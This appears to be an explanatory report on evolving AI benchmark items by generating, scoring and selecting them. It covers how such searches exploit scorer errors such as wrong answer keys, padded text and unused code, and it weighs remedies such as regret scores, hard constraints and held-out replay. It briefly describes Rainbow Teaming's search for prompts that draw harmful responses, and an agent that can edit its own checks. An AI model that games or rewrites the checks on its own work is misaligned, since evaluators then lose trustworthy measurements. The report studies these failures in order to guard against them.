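# Evolving Test Items for AI Models by Generating, Scoring and Selecting: How the Search Can Exploit Its Scorer, and What Guards Against It

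## What is a generate-score-select loop, and why evolve test items?

A generate-score-select loop is a program that builds test questions for AI models. It writes many candidates, scores each by how current models do on it, keeps the ones that score best and starts again from those. Builders of AI benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks used to compare models) have run full loops of this kind since about 2024, in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and safety.

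One round might start with a problem that asks how many ways a person can climb ten stairs, taking one or two at a time (the answer is 89). A language model writes a hundred variants, each with its own answer. In one, the climber can't step on the seventh stair (the answer is 26), and in another, the climber can also take three stairs at a time. A stronger and a weaker model then attempt all hundred. Both solve seventy, neither solves fifteen, only the weaker solves three, and only the stronger solves twelve. The program keeps only those last twelve, and the language model rewrites them into the next hundred.

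An **item** is a question, task or scenario together with its **answer key**, the reference answer or test code that decides whether a response counts as correct. The stair problem's key is 26. The **generator** is the program, usually a language model, that writes or alters candidate items. The **scorer** gives each candidate a number, its **fitness**, which the loop uses to rank candidates and decide which to keep. In the round above, the fitness is 1 if only the stronger model solves the item and 0 otherwise, so the scorer consists of the two models' answers and the key. Other loops add a **judge**, a language model that grades responses or the items themselves. **Loop models** (some papers say proxy models) are those whose answers feed the fitness during the search, while **held-out models** play no part in generating, scoring or selecting the items. **Selection pressure** is how strongly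 the loop favours high fitness. Keeping twelve candidates in a hundred applies mild pressure if done once and strong pressure if done ten times over.

The rule in the stair round rewards **discrimination**, which is how well an item separates stronger from weaker models. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) define it exactly, using a formula from educational testing. A model of ability θ answers an item correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where b is the item's difficulty and a its discrimination. With a = 0.5, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 62% of the time and a model one unit below it 38%; with a = 3, the figures are 95% and 5%. They found that many of the low-discrimination items in existing benchmarks were mislabelled, which supports using discrimination as a criterion. However, they estimated it from 102 models,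 and the stair round uses two. A **failure screen** is a cruder rule that keeps an item only if given models get it wrong. Applied to the two models in the stair round, it would have kept the fifteen variants that neither solved.

### Why search for items at all

Fixed benchmarks become less useful as models approach the maximum score. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover by playing, came out in March 2026, as the developer Simon Willison noted on his weblog. Half a year later, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% under the standard set-up and 99.9% under one that preserves the model's own reasoning between requests. Scores also rose on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* put GPT-5.4 Pro, a model from March 2026,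 at 38%, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98% for the September model. The sixty-point rise is not a clean measurement, because the second figure is OpenAI's own and Epoch AI corrected the problem set in between, but it is large even with those caveats.

These may be extreme cases. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models score so close together near its ceiling that noise could account for the differences. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first- and fifth-placed models divided by the standard error of that gap. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or above, which corresponds to a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. Among benchmarks under two years old, the share was 42.9%. The count calls for some caution because their standard error treats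 a benchmark of 10,000 items as though it had 100. When they used the raw size instead, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, although the ranking hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92).

Public benchmark questions also leak into the text that companies use to train their next models, and a model can then recall an answer that it could not have worked out. Liu, Dineen and colleagues (2025) give this as their reason for evolving items in *ArenaBencher*. Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, increasingly reflect training on the repositories behind the tasks. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that keeping questions secret, the obvious remedy, slows saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to be conclusive.

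Writing test items by hand and trying them out on people is also expensive. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a specialist needs several hours to solve a typical FrontierMath problem and days to solve the hardest ones, and writing one probably takes at least as long. To measure how well people do on its games, ARC Prize paid members of the public $115 per 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game completed. With about 500 participants, that comes to at least $57,500, even if each attended only one session. By contrast, *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) reports a cost of about $15 for a run of its loop. A run has eight rounds of five topics with fifty questions each, so it can produce up to 2,000 questions at under a cent each. Expert-written items can also contain errors, and Epoch AI's June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems.

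### Three designs that go by one name

Papers call benchmarks "evolving" or "dynamic" whether or not the scores of old candidates influence what the generator produces next, which is a crucial difference between procedures.

In one-off filtering, the scores do not influence which items are generated. The builder collects or generates a pool, scores it and keeps the best part. The random-search baseline in *An Evolutionary Framework for Automatic Optimization Benchmark Generation via Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on a system named LLM-EBG, generates each candidate independently of all earlier ones. Such a filter can let a faulty item through, and may even score it above sound ones, but it cannot lead to more items with the same fault, because the pool does not depend on the scores.

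When a loop breeds new items from survivors, the population can adapt to the scorer. GeneBench, the system in *Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), picks parents at each iteration with a probability proportional to their fitness, then applies transformation operators to them. Even if the operators don't use scores, whatever raised a parent's fitness tends to pass to its offspring, whether that was a hard reasoning step or a mistake in the answer key.

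A generate-score-select loop must select items by their scores, not just mutate them over many rounds. *AutoEvoEval* (Wu and Liu, 2025) chains together 22 fixed edits, such as adding a plausible wrong option or replacing the correct one with "None of the above", and checks after each round that the items remain solvable. But as described, the procedure never chooses among items by how models score on them, so no measure of fitness guides the changes.

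In the remaining design, the generator's prompt includes past scores. AutoBencher's prompt contains a running list of earlier topics with a model's accuracy on each (important events of the Second World War, 0.9; history of science, 0.7) and a request for topics on which accuracy will be low. To measure the list's contribution, Li and colleagues removed it, so the generator had to guess which topics were difficult, and kept the final selection among its proposals the same. Difficulty in the table is the best model's error rate.

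| Subject | Human-written sets | Loop without the list | Loop with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.103 | 0.257 | 0.440 |
| Economics | 0.056 | 0.206 | 0.321 |
| Science | 0.400 | 0.144 | 0.475 |

Reading the scores made the items harder in all three subjects, and in science more than tripled the error rate. (Li and colleagues also write that the loop without the list beat the human-written sets on every metric. The science row contradicts this, so either the sentence or the figure is off.)

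Many systems combine the two adaptive designs. ArenaBencher puts the best items of each round into the next prompt as examples. *Project Auto-World* (2026) evolves the programs that generate its items by giving a language model two earlier programs, chosen with a bias towards the fittest, and having it write an improved one. *MetaBench-Harness* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest, with an agent that reads all the past code, items and execution traces and then revises the whole generating procedure. In its run on programming tasks, 11 of the 28 edits concerned measurement, which covers unit tests, edge-case checks and performance tracking. Chen and colleagues think these edits make the evaluation more rigorous, and they may well be right. But the edits also mean that the search can change part of its own scorer as well as adapt to it.

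Their ablation, like AutoBencher's, showed that feedback has a strong effect. The held-out model DeepSeek-V3.1 solved all the mathematics problems written without feedback from model runs, but only 32% of those from the full loop. Neither ablation alone shows how much of the added difficulty comes from sound items, since a model's accuracy also falls on broken ones.

### A short history

The practice of choosing test items by what models get wrong predates these systems. In 2018, Rowan Zellers and colleagues introduced adversarial filtering with SWAG, a test of common sense in which a model has to pick the right continuation of a scene. A language model wrote far more wrong endings than the test needed, classifiers learned to spot them, and the program replaced the easily spotted ones with others from the pool. HellaSwag followed in 2019, with stronger models both writing the endings and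 spotting them. Adversarial filtering made many passes over a fixed pool.

Around the same time, researchers had people write questions and try them on a live model, then kept the questions it got wrong. *Adversarial NLI* (2020), which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, was built this way, and Li and colleagues count it among the forerunners of their search. Dynabench (2021) made the method into an ongoing platform, and Akhtar and colleagues cite it as an example of data collection that helps a benchmark resist saturation. But with this method, a person has to write every question.

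Language models then began writing the test items. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues used one model to write prompts that drew harmful output from another, and in 2023 LM-Examiner had a model write benchmark questions from its own memory. Those questions were easy. In 2024 AutoBencher began using the scores to guide the next round of questions, and ArenaBencher followed in 2025. Li and colleagues report that ChatGPT correctly answered over 97% of LM-Examiner's questions and about 60% of AutoBencher's. The systems of 2026 borrow openly from program search. For example, *Project Auto-World* builds on FunSearch, a method in which a language model repeatedly improves programs for solving mathematical problems.

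### Better tests, or an exploited scorer?

In the stairs variant that forbids the seventh stair, the generator could mistakenly enter 63 in the key, which is the number of ways that do use that stair. The program would then mark the weaker model wrong for correctly answering 26. If the stronger model made the same mistake as the generator, it would answer 63 and pass. The item would receive the top fitness and become a parent of the next round. A failure screen wouldn't protect against the bad key either, because if both models correctly answered 26, both would be marked wrong and the screen would keep the item.

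In expert-written sets, too, the answer key sometimes doesn't match the question. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a public sample problem with an error in its statement, which several models had answered correctly as written. A loop that rewards difficulty would have scored this problem higher because those answers counted as failures.

When fitness rises over the rounds, the benchmark may have improved or the search may have found the scorer's mistakes, and the rise alone isn't enough to tell which. In LLM-EBG, a language model evolves numerical problems on which one optimisation method beats another. LLM-EBG ran the search in both directions, favouring a genetic algorithm in one and its rival, differential evolution, in the other. Every run produced a problem on which the favoured method won all trials. That was the purpose of the search, and it doesn't show that either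 method is better in general. Similarly, a builder who sees only that fitness has reached its target has learned little more than that the loop can satisfy its scorer.

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes, which is now known as Goodhart's law. In a generate-score-select loop, a **Goodhart effect** occurs when scores keep improving under selection while the quality they are meant to measure does not improve or gets worse.

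Builders can put two checks between the search and the published benchmark. The first is a **pilot**, a trial run of candidate items whose results decide promotion and do not count as benchmark results. **Promotion** moves an item that met stated criteria from the candidate pool into the frozen benchmark. The second check is **held-out replay**, this report's own term for running the frozen, promoted items again with samples, models, judges or key checks that the selection never used. For the stair problem, it could be a few lines of code that list and count every permitted climb. The code would return 26 regardless of what the two models had answered.

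## What do existing loops reward?

The rule in the stair round rewarded discrimination, but published loops mostly reward difficulty, which is simpler. AutoBencher, ArenaBencher, EvolMathEval and GeneBench all use difficulty rather than discrimination to guide the search, though AutoBencher adds a term for discrimination afterwards, when it ranks what the search has found. AutoBencher and ArenaBencher measure difficulty from models' answers. EvolMathEval and GeneBench compute it from the item's text, without asking any model to solve the item.

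### Difficulty measured from models' answers

AutoBencher searches over topics rather than single questions. In each round GPT-4 Turbo proposes topics, and the program discards those whose Wikipedia article has fewer than 500,000 views. GPT-4 Turbo then writes questions and answers for each remaining topic, using what Li and colleagues call privileged information, which is material the loop models don't have access to. For history, economics and science, this is the text of Wikipedia articles. For mathematics, it is a set of Python libraries. GPT-4 Turbo writes code along with each mathematics question, and the code's output becomes the answer key. When Li and colleagues removed the privileged information in economics, the strongest models answered every question correctly and the median model scored 95%.

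A loop model (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral-8x7B or Mistral-7B) answers the questions, and its accuracy on each topic goes into the next prompt. The search stops after eight rounds. Seventeen models then answer the questions on the proposed topics, and the program ranks the topics by

J = novelty + difficulty + 10 × separation.

Difficulty is 1 minus the best model's accuracy. Separation is the average distance between each model's accuracy and all models' mean accuracy. To measure novelty, the program fits a linear regression that predicts the models' accuracies on the new topic from their accuracies on existing datasets. Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the predicted and actual accuracies. The program selects the topic with the highest J, and GPT-4 Turbo writes 300 to 500 questions on it. Novelty and separation can therefore only affect the choice among topics already found by searching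 for low accuracy.

Li and colleagues report that their generated sets are 22% more difficult than human-written sets and have a 27% lower rank correlation with earlier results. They also write that the improvements hold in every domain, but in their results table difficulty fell from 0.606 to 0.113 in the multilingual domain, and separation fell from 0.178 to 0.122 in mathematics. Removing the running list of past scores lowered both difficulty and novelty, but the error ranges for novelty overlap in all three subjects tested. In history, for example, novelty fell from 0.39 to 0.24.

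Separation is the least reliable of the three terms. With fifty questions per topic, its standard deviation from sampling alone is about 0.022, which becomes 0.22 in J after the weight of ten, compared with 0.095 from novelty and 0.039 from difficulty. The reported values are also hard to reproduce. Li and colleagues give a separation of 0.026 for the evolved economics set and 0.011 for the human-written one, which consists of economics subjects from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. But applying their formula to the accuracies they list for all 17 models gives about 0.07 for the evolved set and 0.15 for MMLU, the opposite order. Perhaps they computed the term on fewer models. The listed accuracies do show that models scored much closer together on the evolved set. GPT-4 Turbo scored 85% on the MMLU subjects and Vicuna-7B, a much smaller model, scored 52%, but on the evolved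 questions they scored 62% and 60%.

Crowd workers also checked the answer keys for the knowledge questions, comparing each question and answer with a passage from the source article, or with the whole article if the passage didn't settle it. Doctoral students in computer science checked the mathematics. Overall, the checkers judged about 5% of the items wrong, around 3% in mathematics and economics and 7% in history and science. This is respectable, since Li and colleagues cite 1–5% for human-written sets. But a question can agree with its article and still be unclear. One of the science items they print is barely grammatical and asks what the carbon isotope ratio of buried organic matter is "below normal".

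Li and colleagues' most informative experiment tested whether the difficulty came from the topics or from how GPT-4 Turbo writes questions. Crowd workers with access to Wikipedia wrote their own questions on the winning topics. In economics, the best model's error rate was 0.056 on the existing human-written set, 0.321 on the evolved questions and 0.130 on the workers' questions, so the topic accounts for a little over a quarter of the increase. In history it accounts for about half. In science, the workers' questions were easier (0.268) than the existing set (0.400). The workers' questions kept more of the novelty, almost all of it in science and most of it in economics. Li and colleagues take these results as confirmation that the topics are what models find hard, which seems a generous reading.

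The workers may have written easier questions, but their questions separated the models better than the evolved ones in economics (0.042 against 0.026) and science (0.057 against 0.031). In those subjects, GPT-4 Turbo's questions were harder but no better at telling models apart.

ArenaBencher starts from an existing item and tries to keep the tested ability the same. GPT-4o first describes the skill the item requires, such as multi-step arithmetic. It then writes five new versions meant to test that skill and, acting as judge, discards any whose answer or purpose looks wrong. Three models from a pool of six attempt each remaining version, and that version's fitness is their average loss, which rises as the models do worse. The three versions with the highest loss serve as examples in the next prompt, and after three rounds the version with the highest loss replaces the original item. The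 program draws a new set of three models each time and evens out how often each model takes part, so that no single model's weaknesses dominate.

On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the best model's error rate rose from 9.9% to 41.4%. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, it rose from 31.4% to 47.0%. Three annotators examined 100 of the evolved GSM8K items and rated 96 correct and 95 faithful to the original aim. Liu and colleagues also print a flawed item that the judge accepted. It left out the time limit needed to compare two distances, which made it unsolvable, and it required a division that the original didn't.

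Liu and colleagues say in their abstract that the method improves separability, but in its default form separability fell in all three domains: from 15.2 to 12.2 on GSM8K, from 17.1 to 14.5 on a set of harmful requests and from 8.5 to 7.2 on CommonsenseQA. (With one loop model instead of three, it rose in the last two.) They also aim for fairness, which they define as 100% minus the average deviation in the models' failure rates. A model's failure rate is 1 minus its accuracy, so this deviation equals separability. Fairness is therefore 100% minus separability (84.8 and 15.2 on the original GSM8K), and no revision of a benchmark can raise both. The fitness formula can also work against separability, because averaging the loss favours items that every model fails, and these don't separate the models.

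### Difficulty measured from the text

*EvolMathEval* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds problems backwards from their answers. The program picks five whole numbers between 1 and 20, writes five equations that they satisfy and checks that no other solution exists. Six operators then complicate the problem. One adds equations about unrelated quantities, and another adds vague relations between the original quantities. The other four each add one thing: an approximate shortcut to the answer, a false causal link, a background story or a passage on an unrelated subject, often science fiction. A crossover step links two problems, so that a solver needs the answer to the first to fill in a number in the second.

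The fitness is a weighted sum of eight features. Wang and colleagues measured each feature's correlation r with models' accuracy, along with its p-value, and made the weight proportional to r(1 − p), with the sign chosen so that a higher total should mean a harder problem. The largest weight, +0.19, went to the noise ratio, the share of the text without mathematical terms. The number of equations and the number of variables each got −0.15, and a language model's difficulty rating got −0.13. A problem therefore scores lower if it has more equations or if a language model rates it as harder. Suppose that 60 words in a 100-word problem are mathematical, so the noise ratio is 0.4. Adding 100 words about a space colony would raise the ratio to 0.7 without changing the mathematics.

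Padding was associated with lower accuracy in their data, and ignoring irrelevant text is a useful skill. But it is a different skill from solving equations, and the formula rewards it more.

The program has an unusual selection rule. It keeps problems that score above −0.5 unchanged, unless one of their features falls in the bottom 1%, and sends the rest back through the operators. It stops after two generations because further ones make the text long-winded and hard to read. Across the ten models Wang and colleagues list, average accuracy was 48% on problems that failed the fitness test, 41% on problems that passed it, and 27% on the failed problems after another round through the operators. The fitness formula thus picked out problems that were about 7 points harder, while rerunning the operators lowered accuracy by about 20 points, so most of the added difficulty came from the operators.

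To guard against broken problems, the program checks that the final text still contains all the original formulas, and 99.3% of one 300-problem set passed. It doesn't check whether the added statements are true. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the exact equations give 20 cups, 7 milk bottles and 5 pencils. According to an added sentence, the number of cups minus the number of pencils is approximately the number of milk bottles plus 2, but the actual values are 15 and 9. On problems with an approximate shortcut to the answer, Wang and colleagues attribute 77% to 100% of models' errors to following the shortcut, which they regard as a flaw in the models' reasoning. It may well be a flaw, but a solver who reads in a word problem that two quantities are roughly equal has some reason to believe it.

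GeneBench, the system in *Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, evolves 714 Python programs from four existing benchmarks. Models then have to predict a program's inputs or outputs, translate the program into Java, or repair bugs in it. The system's 22 operators rewrite a program without changing what it does, for instance by nesting a loop, starting a thread or calling an outside library. The complexity score is the average of seven counts, such as branches, nesting levels and library calls, each divided by its average in SWE-bench (the collection of real software repairs) and capped at 1. The readability score averages 13 other counts in the same way, with smaller counts scoring higher.

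The search first discards any candidate that fails the original program's tests, that the style checker PyLint rates below the original, or that has any readability count at or above the SWE-bench average. It then uses NSGA-II, a standard algorithm for problems with several goals, to find the Pareto front. A candidate is on the front if every other candidate that does better on one score does worse on the other. The search breeds the next round from the most complex fifth of the front. It ends when a candidate reaches the maximum complexity or an hour has passed, and the most complex candidate on the front enters the benchmark.

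Ties aside, the most complex candidate in the population is always on the front. Choosing the most complex member of the front therefore gives the same program as ignoring the readability score and choosing the most complex candidate overall. Readability affects the final choice only through the filters.

Average complexity rose from 0.08 to 0.21, readability fell from 0.73 to 0.65, and the performance of 13 models dropped by 35.2% on average. In a printed example, the evolved program is twenty times as complex as the original by the formula, but much of what it does has no purpose. It runs a statistical test on six fixed numbers, shuffles three more and uses neither result. It also starts a thread and immediately waits for it to finish. The program still passes the tests because the unused code doesn't change its output, and PyLint gives it 9.62 out of 10.

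The paper offers outside evidence that the added complexity is realistic. Models repaired 66.4% of bugs in one benchmark's original programs and 45.3% in the evolved versions. In another benchmark, the rate fell from 32.1% to 20.6%. Both rates moved towards the models' 17.6% on a selection of real bugs from SWE-bench. This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because adding useless code could lower the repair rate just as much as adding realistic code.

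### The ingredients, and how to fake them

For every quality a builder might want, an item can score well on the measure and still be of little use in a test.

| Ingredient | How the four systems handle it | Cheapest way to score high |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Best model's error rate (AutoBencher), average loss (ArenaBencher), text features (EvolMathEval), code features (GeneBench) | A wrong key where models' answers count; padding where text features count |
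| Discrimination | A term in AutoBencher's final ranking; absent from the other fitness formulas | A wrong key that only some models match, or an answer format that some models get wrong |
| Novelty | A term in AutoBencher's final ranking | Questions so noisy that they shuffle the usual order of models |
| Validity | Source articles and code (AutoBencher), a judge (ArenaBencher), a formula check (EvolMathEval), tests and a style checker (GeneBench) | A fault that the check doesn't cover, such as a misleading sentence or unused code |
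| Diversity | No term in any formula; ArenaBencher keeps one successor per original item, and GeneBench never repeats an operator at the same place | The same item with new names and numbers |

Wang and colleagues tried a diversity measure based on how similar a problem was to others in the set. They dropped it because it showed no significant correlation with accuracy (p = 0.79). That decision was consistent with their method, but it shows a limit of fitting weights to predict difficulty. A quality unrelated to difficulty gets a weight of zero, even if the benchmark needs it.

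Novelty is perhaps the easiest to misread. If a 7-billion-parameter model outscores a much larger one on some topic, the larger model may have a gap in its knowledge, which is what Li and colleagues hope to find. But random errors in the answer keys also bring the models' accuracies closer together and change their ranking, and the formula doesn't separate the two causes.

### Adding, multiplying and forbidding

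In a weighted sum, a high value on one term can make up for a zero on another. From the reported figures, AutoBencher's winning economics topic scores about 0.43 + 0.32 + 10 × 0.026 = 1.01. If fifty questions all had wrong answer keys and no model ever matched them, difficulty would be 1 and separation would be zero, so J would be 1.00 before adding novelty. Only the privileged information, which is not part of the formula, guards against such a set entering the benchmark.

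Multiplying the terms prevents this, because a zero in any term makes the product zero. One system that evolves its own grading rubric uses a product. When all the terms are above zero, however, a gain in one can still offset a loss in another. An item with a difficulty of 0.5 and a validity of 0.8 scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. A harder but less valid version, with a difficulty of 0.8 and a validity of 0.6, scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and replaces it. Validity fell by a quarter, so difficulty had to rise by a third to keep the score the same, and it rose by 60%. If validity stands for the chance that the answer key is right, the chance that it is wrong doubled from 20% to 40%.

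A hard constraint rules out trading altogether. An item either passes or leaves the pool, and no amount of difficulty buys it back. For validity this seems to me clearly the better choice,

 since a test has no use for a hard question with the wrong answer. A constraint still has two weaknesses. The search has no reason to exceed the threshold, so winners can sit right at it: Fordism, the topic that won AutoBencher's economics run, has about half a million page views against a required 500,000. And the constraint covers only what it measures. Page views describe a topic, not a question, and crowd workers rated 10% of the evolved economics questions as being of no importance, compared with 2% of MMLU's, although the evolved questions had the higher average rating. A constraint also has to stay out of the search's reach, which is not the case in MetaBench-Harness, where the agent can edit the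 checks.

A Pareto front avoids deciding how much validity to give up for more difficulty. Of three items with difficulty and validity of (0.5, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (1.0, 0.0), none beats another on both counts, so all three are on the front, including the third, which is worthless because its validity is zero. The front shows the builder the trade-offs, but a person or a program still has to choose from it. In GeneBench, that final choice is based on complexity alone. A sensible combination would make validity a hard constraint, checked by something other than the generator, and keep the front for qualities that a builder can reasonably trade, such as difficulty and length.

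### Regret and the coin flip

Researchers who train agents in simulated worlds met the same problem earlier. In unsupervised environment design, a program builds the mazes or web pages in which an agent learns, and adapts them to the agent's progress. The obvious approach is to reward the program when the agent fails. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) explains that this rewards the program for creating excessively difficult or impossible environments, from which the agent may learn nothing. An impossible environment, such as a maze without an exit, corresponds to a test item with a wrong answer key.

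The proposed fix was regret, the difference between the best achievable result and the agent's own. An impossible maze has zero regret because even the best possible agent fails in it. The best achievable result is usually unknown, so *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) estimates it with a second agent. Its method, PAIRED, trains the first agent, called the protagonist, and the second, called the antagonist, in the same environments. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) writes the regret as V(antagonist) − V(protagonist), where V is an agent's expected return. If the antagonist succeeds 90% of the time and the protagonist 30%, the regret is 0.6. If both always fail or both always succeed, the regret is zero.

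The stair round scores items by regret, with one attempt per model and the stronger model as the antagonist. This removes items that no model can solve, which is an improvement on rewarding failure. But while a maze simulator determines whether the agent has reached the exit, a generated test relies on an answer key that the generator may have written. The stair problem with 63 as its key can therefore still earn the maximum regret.

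Regret also makes the search depend on the antagonist. The 2021 paper notes that if the antagonist stops improving, the builder program can't train the protagonist any further. In a benchmark loop, items that the strongest loop model can't solve score zero, even if they are sound. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes another failure, which occurs once the agent's regret has reached its lowest achievable bound everywhere. The program then samples only environments where regret can't fall any further, and learning stagnates even though the agent could still improve elsewhere. A benchmark loop could get stuck similarly if it kept returning to the one weakness that most separates its two models.

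Another proposal needs only one agent. It gives each environment a score of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of success. The score is zero for environments that the agent always or never solves, and is highest, at 0.25, when p = 0.5. *No Regrets* (2024) compared environments chosen by this score with those chosen by common approximations of regret. With one approximation, agents already solved the chosen environments 85% of the time on average, and the mean value of p(1 − p) was 0.01. The paper found no significant correlation between the approximations and p(1 − p). The environments chosen by its own method had success rates of around 50%.

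This is a sensible target for training, because a task that the agent solves half the time leaves it room to learn. It is flawed for testing because it also rewards questions that the model answers by guessing. If the model guesses between two options, p = 0.5 and the question gets the full 0.25. A question that the model guesses blindly among four options scores 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19, more than a sound problem that it solves nine times in ten (0.09).

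Using several models doesn't remove the flaw if the loop pools their answers. Suppose that ten models attempt two items. On the first, five models always succeed and five always fail. On the second, all ten guess between two options. The pooled success rate is 0.5 for both, and so both score 0.25. A standard identity shows what has gone wrong:

pooled p(1 − p) = average of each model's own p(1 − p) + variance of p between models.

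The first item's 0.25 comes entirely from variance between models, and the second's entirely from the models' own randomness. Only variance between models helps to tell them apart. A loop can separate the two by running each model several times on the same item, which multiplies the number of runs. It also has to check which models succeed, because the variance would be the same if only the five weakest models solved the item.

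### Keeping more than one kind of item

All these formulas score each candidate or topic on its own, so the highest-scoring candidates may all be alike. AutoBencher is an extreme case because it returns a single topic. Its economics benchmark consists of questions on Fordism. When Li and colleagues allowed more randomness in the proposals, another run produced questions on trade disputes over rare earths, with similar scores. Either set may reveal something about models' knowledge of its topic, but it can't reveal much about their knowledge of economics as a whole.

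Quality-diversity search deals with this by limiting which candidates compete. In MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, the builder chooses a few descriptors and uses them to divide the possible candidates into a grid of cells. Each cell keeps only its best candidate, and a new candidate competes only with the one in its own cell. For stair problems, the descriptors could be the number of forbidden steps and the number of allowed stride lengths. A variant with one forbidden step would then never replace a variant with three stride lengths, even if it scored higher.

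Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2024 with Rainbow Teaming, which searches for prompts that draw harmful responses. Its grid has one axis for the category of harm and one for the style of attack. The program picks an existing prompt, and a language model rewrites it to fit a chosen cell. A judge then compares the response to the new prompt with the response to the one already in that cell, and the program keeps the prompt that drew the more harmful response. Ten categories and ten styles would give up to a hundred prompts of different kinds, whereas a plain search might return a hundred versions of its best one.

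The protection covers only differences that the descriptors capture. If a phrase confuses the judge in every category of harm, items containing it can win in every category. Rare kinds of item are also a problem, because a cell that receives only a few candidates keeps the best of them even if all are poor. Selection within a cell still depends on fitness, so a stair problem with the wrong answer key and the maximum score stays in its cell for the rest of the search. No sound problem can score higher and replace it.

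## Why does selection favour the scorer's mistakes?

The search kept the stair problem with the wrong key because the scorer's mistake happened to raise its score. Scorers also make mistakes that lower an item's score, but the search discards those items. Selecting the highest-scoring items therefore favours those whose scores are mistakenly high, even if the scorer is right on average.

A simple model gives the size of the effect. Write an item's fitness as

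S = V + E,

where V is the item's true quality and E is the scorer's error. In the stair round, V might be the discrimination that the item would show across many held-out models with a correct key. E covers everything else that moves the score, such as a lucky guess, a quirk of the two loop models or a wrong answer key. Suppose that V and E are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with means of zero and standard deviations σV and σE.

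To estimate V from the score, look for the multiple b for which the remainder V − bS is uncorrelated with S. The covariance of the remainder with S is σV² − b(σV² + σE²), which is zero when b = σV²/(σV² + σE²). For normal variables like these, uncorrelated means independent, so at that value of b the score carries no further information about the remainder, which averages zero. Hence

expected V, given S = s, is s × σV²/(σV² + σE²).

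Test designers call this fraction the reliability. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items.

With σV = σE = 1, the reliability is one half and the scores have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score among 100 candidates is about 3.5, of which 1.8 is real. The table repeats the calculation for other pool sizes and for a better scorer with a quarter of the error variance (σE = 0.5, reliability 0.8).

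| Candidates | Best score, σE = 1 | Its true quality | Best score, σE = 0.5 | Its true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Harder selection still improves the items here, since the best of 1,000 is truly about twice as good as the best of 10. But with the noisier scorer, half of the apparent gain is error at every pool size. Improving the scorer helps about as much as enlarging the pool, since the best of 100 under the better scorer (2.2) almost matches the best of 1,000 under the noisier one (2.3). A builder could cut the error variance to a quarter by averaging four independent scorings of each of the 100 items, which takes 400 scorings instead of 1,000. Averaging reduces only errors that vary from one run to the next, so it doesn't help when a wrong answer key marks the same answer wrong all four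 times.

The difference between luck and lasting faults matters more once a loop breeds new items from its winners. Suppose the best of 100 items, which scored 3.5, is scored again. Its second score will average 1.8 if the error was luck, but will be 3.5 again if the error came from a fault in the item. Luck makes selection less accurate in every round, but its errors don't accumulate across rounds, whereas inherited faults can.

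### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this bias the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who makes unbiased estimates of the value of several options and picks the highest should expect to be disappointed. In its simplest example, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. In 1950, the psychologist Edward Cureton had made a similar point about choosing test items.

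The disappointment shrinks when the options really differ, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first calculated. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives the revised figures. When the true values are one standard error apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54, corrected from 0.22. When they are two standard errors apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21, corrected from 0.05, so a search that usually picks the best option can still overstate its value.

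*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that the choice may be sensible and that the forecast is at fault. It also describes the case where someone makes many separate choices and averages their values. A builder does this when replacing each item in a benchmark with the best of several new versions, as ArenaBencher does. Suppose that five versions of each item are equally hard and their measured error rates differ only by luck, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The version that looks hardest will, on average, look about 5.8 points harder than it is. If the builder reports the scores used for the selection, the benchmark's average will also be about 5.8 points too high. Adding more items doesn't help, because selection biases the items' scores in the same direction.

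Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The analyst starts from a prior belief about how good options usually are and moves each estimate towards it, moving noisier estimates further. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and in the normal model it means multiplying each score by its reliability. If every candidate has the same error variance, shrinkage lowers the forecast for the best of 100 from 3.5 to 1.8 but doesn't change the ranking.

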